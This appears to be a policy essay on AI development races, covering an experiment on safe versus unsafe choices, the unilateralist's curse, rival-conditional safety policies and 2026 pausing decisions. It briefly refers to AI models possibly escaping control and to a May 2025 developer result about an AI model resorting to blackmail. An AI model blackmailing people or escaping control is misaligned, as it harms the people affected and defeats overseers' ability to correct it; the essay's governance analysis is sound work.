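In each round, both players chose between safe and unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player forward one step, while an unsafe choice moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds, then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round, so the average length was nine. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 units of experimental money, or the two split it if they tied.

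A player who won or tied could still suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned. The chance of a setback was the share of their choices that were unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. For example, a winner who chose unsafely in half the rounds of the 60% version had a 30% chance of a setback.

Before the experiment, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would choose safe development more often at 90% than at 60%. They found no significant difference. People's general willingness to take risks, measured in a separate task, did not predict their choices either. The researchers added the 10% version later.

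The size of the prize may help explain why the maximum risk mattered so little. If both players choose safe development in all nine rounds, each earns 59. If one of them makes a single unsafe choice, that player wins the whole prize and earns 110.4. Even in the 90% version, the chance of losing this is only 10%, so the unsafe choice is worth about 99 on average. Anyone who expected a completely safe opponent therefore had a strong reason to take a small risk.

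The opponent's last choice was the clearest predictor of what people did. Among players who were level with their opponent and had just chosen safe development, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just made one, enough to raise a 50% chance to 65%. Players who made an unsafe choice in the first round also tended to make more unsafe choices later.

The evidence on falling behind is weaker, despite the paper's title. After both players chose safe development in a round, each step a player was ahead reduced the odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter. This effect was barely statistically significant, and it was not significant when the researchers excluded first-round choices.

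Fernández Domingos and Han warn that these findings were exploratory. They looked for the patterns after their main predictions had failed, so another experiment would have to confirm them. They also caution against concluding that one player's choice caused the other's next one, since both depend on everything that happened earlier in the race.

The experiment is also better evidence about competition than about learning from disclosures. Players saw each other's choices, progress and accumulated risk, and they knew the maximum risk from the start. They could learn from an opponent's unsafe choice that they might lose the race, but nothing new about the danger. A more direct test of such learning would give one player private evidence about the true risk, let that player publish it, and measure whether the other slowed down.

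### When the most optimistic developer decides

Even developers that cared only about the public good could release a dangerous model too often. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that when any member of a group can take an action that affects everyone, and each member relies on its own judgement, somebody will take the action more often than is best for the group.

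Suppose five developers each have a 10% chance of mistakenly judging a dangerous class of model to be safe. If their mistakes are independent, there is a 41% chance that at least one of them will release it. With twenty developers, the chance is 88%. The most optimistic developer makes the decision, and is also the most likely to have underestimated the danger. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) starts from a similar problem in auctions, where the winner may have paid too much because everyone else thought the item was worth less.

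Developers can reduce the problem by treating their rivals' restraint as evidence. Suppose a developer initially thinks a class of model is as likely to be dangerous as safe. Its own test, which is right 70% of the time, gives a clean result and lowers the risk to 30%. It then notices that four rivals could have released similar models but have not. What it should conclude depends on why they held back:

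- If each rival got a warning from its own independent test, the risk is 93%.
- If the first two got warnings and the other two simply followed them, as in a cascade, the risk is 70%.
- If all four held back for reasons unrelated to safety, such as a shortage of chips, the risk is still 30%.

Outsiders can rarely tell these cases apart, because a developer usually publishes a system card only for a model it releases. Developers could help each other by also publishing their reasons for not releasing a model.

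Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which members of a group would be less willing to act alone. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* notes that they concede the historical record does not support it. The principle could also discourage useful disclosures. In May 2025, for example, a developer that deferred to its rivals' silence might not have published an embarrassing result about blackmail. *Rational Unilateralists Aren’t So Cursed* objects instead that people wrongly assume the curse applies to every kind of agent. A developer that already allows for its rivals' restraint has less reason to follow the principle as well.

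Real developers also gain financially from releasing models. The developer that acts first may therefore be the one with the most to gain, even if it is no more optimistic about safety than the others.

### Safety policies that depend on rivals

Some developers' safety policies take rivals' behaviour into account. In April 2025, OpenAI said it might adjust its safeguards if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable protection. It said it would first confirm that the overall risk had changed, would announce any adjustment publicly, and would still keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

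A rival's actions trigger a clause like this, whether or not there is new evidence that the technology is safe. The usual justification is that once a dangerous model is available, a second one adds little risk. This is plausible for some kinds of misuse, since criminals who can already get instructions for a weapon from one company's model gain little from a second source. It is less convincing for loss of control, because each model might escape separately. If each of two models independently has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, releasing the second raises the total risk from 10% to 19%.

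The clause also depends on how a developer interprets silence. Customers are right to be suspicious of a rival that publishes nothing about its safeguards, but a developer that assumes the worst could use that assumption to justify weakening its own. Before doing so, it should have positive evidence that the rival's safeguards are weak, ideally from an outside evaluator.

By the summer of 2026, Anthropic had also dropped its promise to pause development unilaterally. A company could do this without thinking AI had become safer. In an example from Fudenberg and Koh's September paper, a firm that slows down alone until its rival catches up earns about 1.5% less than if it keeps racing, even though both would do better if they slowed down together. A company in that position would refuse to pause alone but would sincerely support a joint pause. Amodei's position at the World Economic Forum was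 consistent with this, but a company that simply didn't want to stop could have taken the same position.

A promise to pause if others do is more credible when outsiders can check whether the condition has been met. The developer would need to say which rivals have to pause, for how long, and who will confirm that they have. Otherwise it can always claim that some rival has not paused.

### Who was following whom in September 2026?

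Amodei called for pacing in September, and Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk, who runs xAI, soon voiced support. They may have been copying him, but they may also have been responding to the same events. By then, the public knew about most of the summer's incidents, and Google also knew about its own incidents.

Developers were also under pressure from their own staff. Fudenberg and Koh cite a statement, dated July 2026, in which 1,386 employees of leading AI companies urged the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed for pacing. If the statement appeared in July, Amodei may have been following his industry's employees as much as leading its executives. Critics have also suggested a commercial motive, warning that government intervention could mainly protect established companies and their profits.

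Endorsing pacing is easy, so it is weak evidence of what any of these executives had learned. The pledges to admit embedded evaluators are more informative, because both companies have since had to agree detailed terms. OpenAI made its pledge and announced its programme after Anthropic did, but gave its evaluators different terms. If OpenAI was copying Anthropic, it copied the idea more closely than the terms. The difference could reflect OpenAI's own view of what evaluators needed to see.

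If developer A halts a training run after an incident and developer B halts a similar run two weeks later, outsiders can't tell from the decision alone whether B was reacting to A or had its own reasons. B's records might show why it stopped.

| Why B paused | What its records would probably show | When it would resume |
|---|---|---|
| A's evidence persuaded it | B ran A's test or searched its own logs before deciding | When its own results showed that it had fixed the problem |
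| It copied A | B decided before doing any checks of its own | Soon after A resumed |
| It was answering public pressure | The decision followed news coverage, a regulator's questions or complaints from staff | When the pressure eased |

If a short pause would cause little disruption and the danger might be serious, B could sensibly copy its rival's pause first and investigate afterwards, as long as it does then investigate.

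By this standard, the clearest case of learning in 2026 is Anthropic's search of its own test runs after the Hugging Face announcement, because Anthropic decided what to report based on what it found. Google's confirmation of the Gemini break-ins looks more like a response to publicity, since it came only after a newspaper report. Even in these cases, outsiders are inferring motives mainly from the dates of events.

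Developers could record when they learned of a rival's disclosure, what they checked and what would have changed their decision. They might not want to publish all of this, but an embedded evaluator could compare the dates with internal messages and report whether the checks came before the decision. Over several incidents, the evaluator could also see whether a developer reacted differently to rivals that published their evidence and rivals that only announced a pause. A developer that reacted the same way to both would probably be following its rivals' actions and ignoring their evidence.
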